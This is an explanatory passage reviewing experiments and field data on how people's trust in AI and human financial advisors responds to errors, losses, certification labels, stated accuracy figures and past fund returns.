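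The AI's quality also changed with the participant's trust, so participants could not learn how good it was by watching its results. The average share it received rose by only about 4.5 points over the 30 turns. Real advisors are not designed to change this way, but a strategy can become less profitable as more money follows it, and its past returns are then a poor guide to future ones.

### How trust changes after each right or wrong answer

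Researchers were studying how trust changes with repeated use long before robo-advisors existed. In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 rounds. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply in the two rounds when it failed.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, repeated the idea with many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory 40 times. Each time, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered, got a recommendation from a computer aid, and made a final choice. They learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Trust changed as follows:

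| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation cancelled out the trust gained from about three right ones. By these averages, trust should grow only if the aid is right more than about three quarters of the time. The final ratings fit this quite well. After 40 rounds, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70 percent of the time, 74 in the 80 percent group and 82 in the 90 percent group. Although participants reacted strongly to single errors, their final trust still reflected the aid's accuracy.

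Yang and colleagues also found signs of outcome bias. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they kept their own choice, even though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. After correct advice, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

However, the participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who followed wrong advice may have trusted the aid more at that moment, so their trust had more room to drop. The researchers also count it as a bias that right advice raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong. But this larger increase seems fairly reasonable, because an aid is most useful when it is right about the things its user gets wrong.

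### Does trust recover?

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) tested whether better results or an explanation could restore a client's lost trust. They ran a three-round vignette experiment with 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds before. Participants imagined that either a human or an AI was recommending funds to them. The first recommendation did well. In the second round, a third of participants got another good result, and the others learned that their fund had lost money. About half of those who lost then read an explanation that mentioned falling biotech shares, global interest rates and the risk of holding too few kinds of investment.

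After the loss, participants trusted the advisor nearly one point less on a seven-point scale than the group that kept getting good results. The effect did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. Han and Ko call the loss an "inaccuracy" by the advisor, but participants could not tell whether it came from poor advice or bad luck.

The reported averages do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that the recovery was incomplete. Between the start and the third round, trust rose from 4.50 to 4.75 among those who suffered a loss and read the explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who suffered a loss without one, though the second rise could be chance. Trust rose from 4.60 to 4.88 in the group without a loss, so the loss had at most a small lasting effect.

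The explanation can't have made much difference to final trust either, since the two averages are almost the same. Han and Ko report a significant effect of the explanation on how trust changed over the three rounds, but because the averages were so similar at the start and the end, this effect must come mostly from the second round. It is weak evidence that an explanation repairs trust in any lasting way. The explanation was also a fixed text, whereas an advisor built on a language model can answer a client's questions about a loss, which might work better or merely sound more convincing.

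Trust recovered less well in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). In the study, 131 people classified images, either sorting geometric shapes into two types or telling photographs from AI-generated pictures. They received advice from a supposed AI, which was actually a program with a set error rate. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75, 60 and 45 percent, and 90 percent again for the last three blocks.

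Participants' trust fell clearly only after accuracy had dropped below 75 percent. It then stayed lower until the end, even though the advice had become as good as it was at the start. This lower trust may be reasonable, because someone who has seen a system's accuracy fall from 90 to 45 percent without warning has learned that it can fall again. Seeing 72 good or fairly good answers doesn't rule that out. An unlucky investment result is different because it may not reveal any fault in the advisor.

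Participants said they trusted the AI less but kept relying on it about as much. They reported using the advice as much as before. Their accuracy fell during the bad blocks and then returned to its earlier level, well above what they had achieved without advice in a previous session.

Clients may stay with an advisor for reasons that have little to do with trust. Lambrecht and colleagues gave people in the UK an experimental portfolio to manage for ten weeks, starting with £50. One group invested without help, a second received a program's recommendations, and for a third the program carried out its recommendations unless the participant overruled it. The portfolios mostly shrank, because even the safest investment lost 10 percent a week. By the last week, 39 percent of those without help had moved everything into the safest investment, compared with 25 percent of those who received recommendations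 and 0.4 percent of those whose program invested automatically. The researchers did not test how trust responded to gains and losses, but participants in the third group could stay invested without making any decision, because the program reinvested their money every week unless they intervened.

### Do losses move trust more than gains?

In the memory experiment, a wrong answer changed trust about three times as much as a right one. Someone who reasons well would also show part of this difference, because errors are more informative when they are rare, though psychologists often describe it as a general rule that trust is hard to gain and easy to lose.

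Suppose a participant wondered whether the aid was right 70 or 90 percent of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that it is the better aid by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, while a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. It therefore takes between four and five right answers to make up for one wrong one. The participants needed about three, so by this standard they did not overreact to errors. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not a probability and we don't know what participants expected of the aid.

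The rule fits the investment experiments less well. In the Mannheim experiment, the stronger reaction when the algorithm fell behind was not statistically significant. In Han and Ko's experiment, one good round undid the effect of a loss. Ahn and colleagues found that reliance grew overall when people saw outcomes, although it dipped after harmful advice. Maier and colleagues fitted a single straight line to good and bad results, so their analysis can't show whether bad results had a stronger effect than good ones.

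Losses seemed to have the larger effect in the robo-advisor experiment, perhaps because they were further from what people expected. An ordinary portfolio of shares loses money in many years even with a good advisor. A single losing year is therefore weaker evidence against an advisor than a wrong answer is against an aid that is right nine times out of ten, and a client who reacts to both in the same way gives the loss too much weight.

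## Experiments on certificates, seals and stated accuracy

A client with good evidence that an advisor was sound would have less reason to lose trust after a losing year. Certificates and proofs could provide that evidence, but neither raised trust in the robo-advisor experiment. Other kinds of quality information have raised trust, including some labels much like the TÜV certificate.

### What people say about credentials and what they choose

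Tausch and colleagues cite Todd and Seay's (2020) analysis of two large surveys, in which about 71 percent of investors who had used robo-advisors called certifications and similar titles very important when looking for a financial advisor. But people can call something important in a survey without acting on it, and the question was about choosing an advisor in general, so the answers don't show how people react to a certificate for a piece of software.

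In the preregistered study by Wischnewski and colleagues, seals generally did not raise trust in AI systems. Participants still wanted seals for formal verification more than any other kind, although they understood them least. Tausch and colleagues report that people also considered such a seal more important than seals for transparency or training data.

*Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014) compared the effect of a credential with the effect of the advice itself. In the experiment, 1,274 Australians watched videos of two actors playing financial advisors. The advisors disagreed on four topics, and on each topic one of them was right. For example, one recommended using an inheritance to pay off credit card debt, while the other recommended putting the money in a savings account instead. The words "Certified Financial Planner", a respected credential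 in Australia, appeared next to one advisor's name for several seconds. Participants chose whose advice to follow, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a A$50 prize draw.

In the first of the four choices, participants were 62.7 percentage points less likely to follow an advisor who gave bad advice, and 4.5 points less likely to follow an advisor without the credential. The credential mattered slightly less than age, as participants were 6.3 points less likely to follow older advisors.

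The comparison favors the advice over the credentials because some of the bad advice was easy to spot. Participants chose correctly 93 percent of the time on credit card debt but only 68 percent of the time on index fund fees. Agnew and colleagues expect credentials to matter more when clients find the advice harder to judge, which is often the case. They cite a study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80 percent of people who had met a financial advisor trusted that advisor, though only 5 percent had received good advice.

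The order of the advice also affected trust. Some advisors gave good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on two hard ones, then good advice on another easy one. Participants rated them about as trustworthy as advisors who had been right every time. The published version of the study, *First Impressions Matter*, takes its title from this pattern.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 240 other people to compare eleven credentials, some of them invented. The genuine Certified Financial Planner came first, but the invented "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation" came second and third. A credential can evidently impress people who don't know what it stands for.

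### Labels that did raise trust

Web seals are small badges showing that an outside body has checked an online shop. Tausch and colleagues cite one study in which seals raised shoppers' trust and eased their worries (Kim and colleagues, 2016), and another that found no effect, perhaps because participants did not know or understand the label (Kim and colleagues, 2008).

Labels for AI have had clearer successes. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, combined 12 interviews with a census-representative survey of 302 people. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy and data protection, but were less suited to easing worries about how well the AI performs.

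*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a label for "trustworthy AI". In the first, 128 people, mostly from Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them for an interview. Half of them saw the label and an explanation of it. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and the intention to use such systems by 1.10.

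The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The short label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points and the long one by 2.63. Effects of more than two standard deviations are very rare in this kind of research, and it is unclear why the short label raised trust more than twice as much as in the first experiment. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and direct messages. Ten of them gave Afghanistan as their country of residence, possibly because it comes first in an alphabetical list, so some people may have answered carelessly.

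The third experiment, with 846 participants recruited to be representative of the UK, is more convincing. The long label raised trust in the system's competence by about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, whereas the results of the robo-advisor experiment are consistent with a certificate effect of at most about 0.13 standard deviations. The label worked about equally well for MyJob and for a system that recommends music, so this experiment did not confirm that labels matter more when the stakes are high. Seeing a system with the label also lowered people's trust in a system without it.

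Participants who saw the label in the third experiment read that a panel of experts from a specialised foundation had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group, and that the label meant the system met "established criteria to be considered trustworthy". They rated their trust in the system moments later, so some of the label's effect may simply be people repeating what they had just read. Participants who saw no label read that the system had not received one, which may have lowered their trust. That lowered trust can't be the whole explanation, because the label also raised trust in the first experiment, where the comparison group read nothing about certification.

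None of these participants used the AI system. In *Certified But Imperfect*, the experiment summarised by OwnYourAI, 644 people used one to help identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, average trust was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without. Afterwards, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's reliability mattered most.

### Telling people how accurate an AI is

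An accuracy figure is more specific than a seal. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested whether such figures help people detect lies. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Two were lying, and the contestants earned money when the judges guessed wrong.

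Participants read five transcripts and were paid for identifying the real person. After their first guesses, they saw an AI advisor's guess for each transcript and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the advisor was right about one, two or three of the five (20, 40 or 60 percent). Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Only some participants learned the advisor's accuracy.

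- With the 20 percent advisor, participants who did not know its accuracy ended up doing worse than they had done alone. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided this loss.
- With the 40 percent advisor, participants also relied on it less when they knew its accuracy. It did not improve their results either way.
- With the 60 percent advisor, participants did better than they had alone, and they relied on it about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy.

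Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. Participants relied too much on the two weaker advisors because they overestimated how accurate those advisors were. The 60 percent advisor was about as accurate as they expected, so they learned nothing new from the figure.

This may help explain the result for FinBot. If participants already assumed that a bank would not offer an investment program that nobody had checked, the certificate only confirmed that belief, whereas news of a failed inspection would have contradicted it.

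Users can also compare a stated accuracy with their own experience. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on what participants observed.

Letting experience override a stated accuracy figure is sometimes a mistake. A system with 60 percent accuracy has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight out of ten cases right. An accuracy figure from thousands of tests is much more reliable than those ten cases, as long as the tests resemble the user's own cases and the firm reports them honestly.

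### Choosing among systems of unknown quality

In what economists call a "market for lemons" (American slang for bad used cars), buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only the price of an average one. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for AI systems that included low-quality systems, or lemons. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three kinds of tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. The systems differed in accuracy and in data quality, which represented how well they would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score and some saw only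 the accuracy. In the market with the most lemons, another group saw both.

Without any scores, participants used AI too little when there were few lemons and too much when there were many, and they learned only slightly from experience. When they saw the accuracy scores, they avoided most of the lemons and did considerably better, enough to offset twice as many lemons. The benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market.

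The scores helped participants choose between systems but did not make them delegate more often. Those who saw both scores delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around 20 percent compared with delegating everything. Tausch and colleagues could have detected only an effect on willingness to use an advisor, because each of their participants saw a single one. A certificate that does not raise trust in FinBot when a client sees it alone might still lead the client to choose it over an uncertified competitor.

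In theory, good firms should publish their scores even if no law requires it. Suppose five robo-advisors match portfolios to clients' risk tolerance in 99, 95, 90, 80 and 60 percent of test cases. If none of them publishes its score, clients can only assume the average, about 85 percent, so the best firm gains by publishing. Once it does, the average of the other four is about 81 percent, so the firm with 95 gains by publishing too, and then the firms with 90 and 80. Only the worst firm has a reason to stay silent, and clients can infer from its silence that its score is low.

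Erlei and colleagues note that this process often stops early in practice. Sellers publish the figures that favor them, delay or hide the others, or make the product too complicated to compare. The process also fails if clients don't treat silence as a bad sign. The participants who read nothing about FinBot's quality trusted it as much as the others did.

Compulsory information has a better record when it is simple and easy to see. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurant kitchens and drew customers to the cleaner restaurants. Customers can compare the grades of nearby restaurants, and they already worry about hygiene. But public ratings can also lead firms to game the measure. Some healthcare providers responded to report cards by choosing which patients to treat. An advisor rated on its clients' losses could likewise turn away anyone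 who wants to take risks.

### Why the certificate and the proof had so little effect

Participants may not have noticed the quality information. Such oversight is a serious problem on real websites, where a seal may be one of a dozen small images. It is less plausible for FinBot, because people who had read about the proof felt they understood the advisor better.

Poor understanding is a more likely explanation, especially for the proof, since people understood verification seals least. But the invented credentials in the Australian study show that a seal can work even when people don't understand it. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing an argument and relying on a quick impression, such as the one an official-looking badge gives. "Master Financial Planner" sounds impressive enough to work by impression alone, but "mathematically verified" may not, since most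 people have never learned to associate the phrase with safe products.

Participants may also have doubted the certifier. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, trust in the AI rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. But TÜV is well known in Germany, so this explanation doesn't fit the certificate very well. Tausch and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted bodies such as TÜV, but they don't report whether participants who trusted these bodies more also trusted the certified FinBot more, which would be a simple check of this explanation.

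Doubt about the source is a more plausible explanation for the proof result. Participants had only a bank's description of its own AI, FinBot. They read that it was "developed in the company" and that a computer had checked its results, but the text named no outside body that had carried out or confirmed the proof.

The information may also have been about the wrong property. People who hand over an inheritance mainly want to know whether they will lose it, and neither text addressed this. The certificate text even included a warning that the certificate did not ensure correct functioning. De Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, told participants that their label stood for trustworthiness. Accuracy figures worked in the lie-detection experiment because participants mainly wanted to know how often the advisor was right, but no certificate can truthfully state next year's returns.

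The last explanation is the "trust tipping point" that Adam and colleagues (2020), whom Tausch and colleagues cite, proposed based on research on web seals. A seal can raise trust in a website that seems untrustworthy, but above a certain level of trustworthiness another seal adds nothing. A bank's website could already be above that level.

The evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Average trust in the FinBot without quality information was only 3.16 out of 5, so it had room to rise. In *Certified But Imperfect*, trust without a certificate was almost the same, at 3.19, and the certificate raised it. The two figures are comparable only if both experiments used the same scale, as their separate measures of trust and vigilance suggest. In the third label experiment, people without a label trusted the competence of the high-stakes system 0.35 points less than that of the low-stakes one.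 If there were a threshold, the label should have had a larger effect for the system that people trusted less, but it raised trust by almost the same amount in both cases (0.81 and 0.77).

Quality information did not bring participants' answers closer together. The standard deviation of trust was 0.84 without it, 0.85 with the certificate and 0.96 with the proof. A threshold that differed from person to person should have narrowed the spread, because the certificate would have raised trust only among the most sceptical participants.

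Another possibility is that the proof reassured some people and put others off, which would explain the wider spread with the proof. If half of them had gained about half a point of trust and the other half had lost as much, the average would not have changed and the spread would have grown to about 0.96. But chance alone would produce a difference in spread this large about one time in eight, so this is only a possibility to test.

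The certificate seems most likely to have had little effect on trust because it covered the wrong property and gave participants no new information. For the proof, participants' poor understanding and the lack of an outside body to vouch for it probably contributed as well. These are inferences from experiments that differ in task, country and wording, among other things. A better test would change one sentence at a time, starting with the warning about correct functioning.

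### When people read too much into a seal

Even when a seal does work, people can think it covers more than it does. Houston and Taylor called this an "expectation gap" in their study of WebTrust, the accountants' seal that led online shoppers to expect better products. Tausch and colleagues cite later work in which users commonly misread web seals and relied on them too much.

Lay people may be especially prone to this with AI. OwnYourAI also summarises interviews in which 15 lay users viewed AI certification more positively than 15 experts did.

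An expectation gap could make a loss more damaging for a certified advisor. Whether it should do so depends on what the client thinks the certificate means. Suppose a certificate has made a client 80 percent sure that an advisor is good, and the advisor then loses 3 percent a year for five years. This loss had a likelihood ratio of 0.70 in the earlier example of two advisors two points apart, so the odds fall from 4 to 2.8 and the probability from 80 to 74 percent. A client without the certificate who started at 50 percent would fall further, to 41 percent. The certificate therefore reduces the loss of trust for a client who understands it.

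Now suppose the client believes that a certified advisor hardly ever loses money, so that such a loss is ten times less likely with a good advisor than with a poor one. The odds that the advisor is good fall from 4 to 0.4, and the probability from 80 to 29 percent. This client now trusts the certified advisor less than the other client trusts the uncertified one, only because of a misunderstanding about what the certificate covers.

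*Certified But Imperfect* provides some evidence of such a backlash. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this shortfall was associated with lower trust. But this effect was indirect, one path in a statistical model, and certification had no direct effect on trust after use. Certification also helped people using unreliable systems follow the AI's advice more often when it was correct.

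The robo-advisor experiment found no clear sign that a loss reduced trust more when FinBot was described as certified or verified. This may be because neither description had raised trust, so there was little extra trust to lose. The warnings in both descriptions may also have kept expectations realistic. If so, firms face a trade-off, because a warning that prevents disappointment may also remove the seal's appeal.

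### Certificates a retail investor might see

In late 2026, an investor could come across an AI certificate such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to the security blog SimeonOnSecurity, certification shows that a firm documents and reviews its AI processes, but not that its models give consistent answers when someone tries to manipulate them. The blog compares it to ISO 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, because many firms with that certificate still suffer break-ins.

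An ISO 42001 certificate can therefore be genuine and useful without showing whether an advisor's portfolios are suitable for a client, let alone profitable. In the interviews that OwnYourAI summarised, experts and lay users wanted more for high-risk AI, including compulsory certification for each type of use, tests under real conditions and frequent rechecks. If a bank displays its ISO certificate beside a recommended portfolio, clients could easily take the certificate as an endorsement of the portfolio, even though the bank has made no false claim.

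## How real investors respond to past returns

Investors may notice last year's return even if they ignore a certificate. Records of where they put their money show how strongly they react to that return. Unlike most of the experiments above, these records involve people's own savings, but they show only that money moved, so researchers have to infer why.

### Money goes to the winners

Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, followed 690 US share funds from 1971 to 1990. For each fund and year, they calculated how much it grew through new money rather than through returns:

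net flow = (assets at the end − assets at the start × (1 + return)) / assets at the start

If a fund starts the year with $100 million, earns 10 percent and ends with $125 million, investors have added $15 million, so the net flow is 15 percent. Sirri and Tufano ranked each fund's return against funds of the same type and compared the rank with the following year's flow, allowing for the fund's size, fees and risk. Their estimates imply these differences:

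| Part of the ranking | Extra growth at its top compared with its bottom |
|---|---|
| Best fifth of funds | 33 percentage points |
| Middle three fifths | 10 points |
| Worst fifth | −1 point (not significant) |

Sirri and Tufano found that investors flocked to the funds with the highest returns, but a terrible year hurt a fund hardly more than a poor one. Their database lacked most funds that had closed, which could have hidden heavy withdrawals from the worst funds. They repeated the analysis for 1987 to 1990, when they had data on the closed funds too, and found the same pattern.

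Fees had a weaker effect than returns. A fund that charged one percentage point more per year grew by about 3 points less, while moving up from the 85th to the 90th percentile of returns added over 8 points of growth. Investors would have done better to give fees more weight than small differences in rank, because fees are certain and recur every year, while those differences are mostly luck. Sirri and Tufano found that investors responded to fee cuts but found no link between fee increases and flows, and fund companies have good reason to publicize only the cuts.

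Because fund companies earn a percentage of the money they manage, this pattern also gives managers a reason to take risks. If a risky bet pays off, investors put in much more money, and if it fails, most of them stay. Sirri and Tufano cite research by Chevalier and Ellison that found some evidence of managers taking more risk late in the year. In the Tilburg experiment, clients who rewarded lucky risks gave their agents the same incentive.

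### Do losers keep their investors?

In the robo-advisor experiment, the loss seemed to affect trust more than the gain did, which is hard to reconcile with investors staying in the worst funds. One reason for the difference is that a fund's net flow combines purchases, which anyone can make after a good year, with withdrawals, which only current owners can make after a bad one.

Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, measured purchases and withdrawals separately. New purchases responded strongly to good performance, and withdrawals to poor performance. Some owners evidently leave after bad results, so the flat line at the bottom of Sirri and Tufano's ranking doesn't prove that owners are indifferent to losses.

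Owners may also have stayed in disappointing funds because moving was expensive. In 1990, about half the funds in Sirri and Tufano's sample charged new investors an entry fee, averaging 5.25 percent. That is about $900 on an account of $17,325, the average size in 1994. Someone who moved every year to the latest winner among the funds that charged a fee would have lost about 5 percent a year in entry fees alone, far more than the likely difference in skill between two managers.

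### Bias, inference or advertising

The net flows responded more strongly to the best funds than to the worst. If investors chase returns because they reasonably take them as a sign of skill, they should have reacted at least as strongly to the worst funds. The research available to Sirri and Tufano suggested that poor performance tended to continue, while the evidence that good performance continued was mixed. The cost of leaving a fund may explain some of the difference in flows.

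Other results fit the idea of reasonable inference better. Sirri and Tufano also ranked the funds by alpha, the return left after subtracting what a fund's exposure to the market would have earned. If the market gains 10 percent and a fund that swings twice as much as the market gains 20, the fund's alpha is about zero despite its high return. When the researchers included both rankings, a high alpha over five years attracted about twice as much new money as an equally high return over the last year, though last year's raw return still had its own effect. Newspapers rarely published alphas at the time, so investors must have learned this some other way, perhaps from professional advisors or from the fund's longer record.

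A high rank in the latest year also attracted about three times as much money as an equally high rank the year before. Sensible investors could produce the same gap, because they would move money mainly in response to new information, and they had already had a year to respond to the older result. The gap may therefore not be an overreaction to recent news, even though both years are equally good evidence of a manager's skill if that skill is constant.

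Advertising is another possible cause. Flows followed returns most closely among funds with high fees, which Sirri and Tufano take as a sign of heavy marketing, and funds that got more media attention grew faster. The economists Ruan and Wei report that about a third of the US industry's fee revenue has historically gone to marketing, mostly sales commissions and distribution costs. Firms have good reason to spend this money on their best-performing funds. An investor who buys an advertised fund may never have seen the others. In that case, the return got the fund noticed, but the investor may have drawn no conclusion about skill.

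Returns, fees, risk, fund size and the popularity of the fund's category together explained about 14 percent of the variation in flows. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, such as investors starting a new job, receiving an inheritance or buying a house.

### Following successful traders

Social trading platforms, where investors can copy other users' trades, rank the most successful traders, so a ranking by past returns is the first thing many followers see. According to *Trading on social trading platforms*, the ranked traders get a share of the profits they make for their followers.

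Roeder and Walter (2019), in *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?*, studied more than 5,300 social trading portfolios that investors could buy on a stock exchange. Better past performance attracted more money, but almost exclusively among the very best portfolios. Investors responded to raw returns rather than alphas, the returns left after accounting for market risk. A trader who took a lot of market risk in a good year could therefore attract as much money as one who picked good investments.

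This is probably the closest that field data come to showing outcome bias, because the investors gave traders credit for what the market had done. But they might have used alpha if the platform had shown it beside each trader's name. Many participants in the experiment on choosing whom to copy used a simple quality rating when they saw one. Roeder and Walter also looked at how visible each portfolio was on the platform's website. Since platforms put successful portfolios at the top of their lists, it is hard to tell whether investors chose a portfolio for its high returns or because they saw it first.

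Being followed can also change how a trader behaves. Pelster (2019), in *Attracting attention from peers*, found that traders traded more and were more willing to take risks after they drew attention from other users. A follower who picks a trader for last year's returns may therefore end up with a riskier portfolio than the one that earned those returns.

The followers' own results can suffer too. In *The impact of peer returns in social trading*, Klocke, Müller-Okesson and colleagues analysed trading records from a platform where users could watch one another. When the traders in their network did well, users were encouraged to trade more, and the extra trading worsened their own performance and made their returns more volatile.

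### What robo-advisor clients did in a crash

If a loss destroys trust in a robo-advisor, its clients should leave when markets crash. In *Good old lockdown*, Boulu-Reshef and Jones examined 15,191 clients of France's leading robo-advisor, which invests in money market funds, bonds and shares. The crash of 2020 lasted from February 20 to April 7. These are the transactions of all clients around that time:

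| 2020 | One-off deposits | Value | Withdrawals | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2,529 | €9.9 million | 74 | €0.9 million |
| March | 3,785 | €10.2 million | 141 | €2.5 million |
| April | 2,963 | €7.3 million | 66 | €0.7 million |

The number of withdrawals nearly doubled in March, but only to about one for every hundred clients. Clients deposited more than four times as much as they withdrew, and by April withdrawals were back below their February level. The number of automatic monthly deposits, which clients could cancel at any time, also kept growing.

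Some of these deposits came from new clients, who had not lost anything yet. Boulu-Reshef and Jones therefore also followed fixed groups of clients who had joined before the crash. Their coefficients imply that the odds of such a client making a one-off deposit on a given day were roughly 50 percent higher during the crash than in normal times. The average size of these deposits also rose.

So these clients did not pull out their money after a loss, and some bought more. They may have had good reason not to blame the advisor. They knew that the pandemic had caused the whole market to collapse, so they could learn almost nothing about the firm's quality from the loss. Participants in the robo-advisor experiment, by contrast, had read that an unsuccessful strategy was partly responsible.

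The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Lockdowns kept people from spending and government support protected many incomes, so clients had spare money when shares became cheap. The clients were mostly men and signed up in their early thirties on average. They had chosen fairly risky portfolios and planned to invest for ten years or more. Older clients close to retirement might have reacted differently.

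In December 2018, during an earlier fall in the market, withdrawals reached 37 percent of the value of deposits, the highest share in the four years of monthly figures. But there were only 73 withdrawals, fewer than in November, and their average size was unusually large. A handful of wealthy clients could have produced the peak. Withdrawals were so rare overall that Boulu-Reshef and Jones left them out of their statistical analysis, so the study can't show which clients left or whether their own losses made them do it.

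There was no consistent sign that clients added money after gains either. When the US stock index was higher, clients who had joined by mid-2019 made one-off deposits slightly more often, while those who joined later made them slightly less often. The index level is only a rough proxy for a client's own return, which depends on when they invested.

### Ignoring the robot when markets fall

Clients can keep a robo-advisor but stop following its advice. Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied one for employee savings plans. It proposes a portfolio and sends an alert when the client's investments drift too far from the target, but the client decides whether to act. According to Amundi's *How can human robot interactions benefit financial decision making*, 22.5 percent of alerts led to rebalancing in a falling market, such as the last three months of 2018, compared with 48 percent in better periods.

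This may mean that clients trusted the program less after losing money, but the figures can't separate distrust of the advisor from fear of the market. After shares have fallen, restoring the planned mix usually means buying more of them, and people who fear a further fall may refuse to do this no matter who recommends it.

Ignoring the alerts seems to have cost clients little on average. Bianchi and Brière found that clients who followed the alerts stayed closer to their plan and earned more, but that automatically rebalancing every portfolio would have raised returns only slightly. Amundi, which runs the service, estimates that using it is associated with a total gain in returns of about 2 percent a year. That estimate comes from the seller, and people who sign up may differ from those who don't.

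### The same advice from a banker and from an AI

None of these records include what clients knew about the quality of the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, controlled what clients knew in an experiment with a large German savings bank. In autumn 2021, they approached customers in two branches and offered them ten real personal loans from an online lending platform as investments. For each loan, customers had €100 to keep or invest. Customers made each decision once before receiving advice and once after, and at least one in ten could expect to be paid according to one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 people.

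The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups. One received advice from an AI. Another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI and had the final say. The third received the banker's advice without being told that an AI had been involved. Both groups that knew about the AI read that, in a test, it had identified 70 percent of the borrowers who failed to repay. The AI and the banker each made seven correct recommendations out of ten.

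Customers followed the banker who had used the AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone. The two sources gave identical advice on four of the loans, and there the shares of decisions that agreed with the advice were as follows:

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

On these four loans, the AI's advice did not increase agreement, even though customers knew its test result and the advice happened to be right every time. Four loans are too few to conclude that customers ignored the AI in general. Across all ten loans and all three groups, agreement rose from 52 to 67 percent.

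Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone had seen no accuracy figure, yet they followed it at least as often as those who knew about the AI. This fits the weak effect of quality information in the FinBot experiment. But unlike the AI's description, the descriptions of the banker included an assurance that the commission rewarded only advice in the customer's interest. Some customers may have responded to that assurance rather than to the presence of a human.

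Yang, Bauer and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online, in which both sources had similar descriptions, gave identical advice and had a stated accuracy of 70 percent. The banker's advantage was smaller, at about 7 points, though the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. The banker's advantage did not depend on how accurate participants had expected each source to be. The researchers conclude that the banker mainly made people feel more comfortable about relying on the advice.

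They also report that customers in the group with the banker and the AI earned payoffs about 45 percent higher than those in the AI group. This figure is misleading because it comes from an analysis of logarithms, in which avoiding a total loss raises the result far more than missing a large gain lowers it. In euros, the average payoff per loan across all three groups fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it.

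For example, both sources advised against one loan, but the borrower repaid, and by the researchers' formula €100 would have become €231. The AI had put the risk of default at 80 percent or more. If that was right, the expected payoff was at most about €46, and keeping the €100 was the better decision. A customer who judged the advice by this result would have blamed the AI for a sensible warning. The customers made all their decisions before they knew any results, so the experiment shows how they responded to the source of the advice without the influence of gains and losses.

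*Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) examines why people resist robo-advice, using a service that automates the portfolio but matches clients at random with human advisors. Its model separates a lasting dislike of dealing with an algorithm from doubts about the algorithm's ability and uncertainty about its performance. In a summary of the study, co-author Ansgar Walther names this dislike as the main cause. A certificate or proof could ease doubts about an algorithm's ability, but it would do little for a client who simply dislikes dealing with software.

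### Warnings and comparisons

US fund advertisements that show past returns must warn that these do not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested this warning in *Worthless Warnings?* and found that people who read it were just as willing to invest in the advertised fund, and expected returns just as high, as people who saw no warning. A stronger warning, which said that high past returns generally don't continue, worked much better.

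The difference makes sense, because the standard warning is only that the future is uncertain. An investor can accept that and still believe that a fund that did well last year will probably do well again. The stronger version contradicts that belief. For a robo-advisor, an equivalent might be a sentence beside the return stating how often advisors with similar results beat the average over the following five years.

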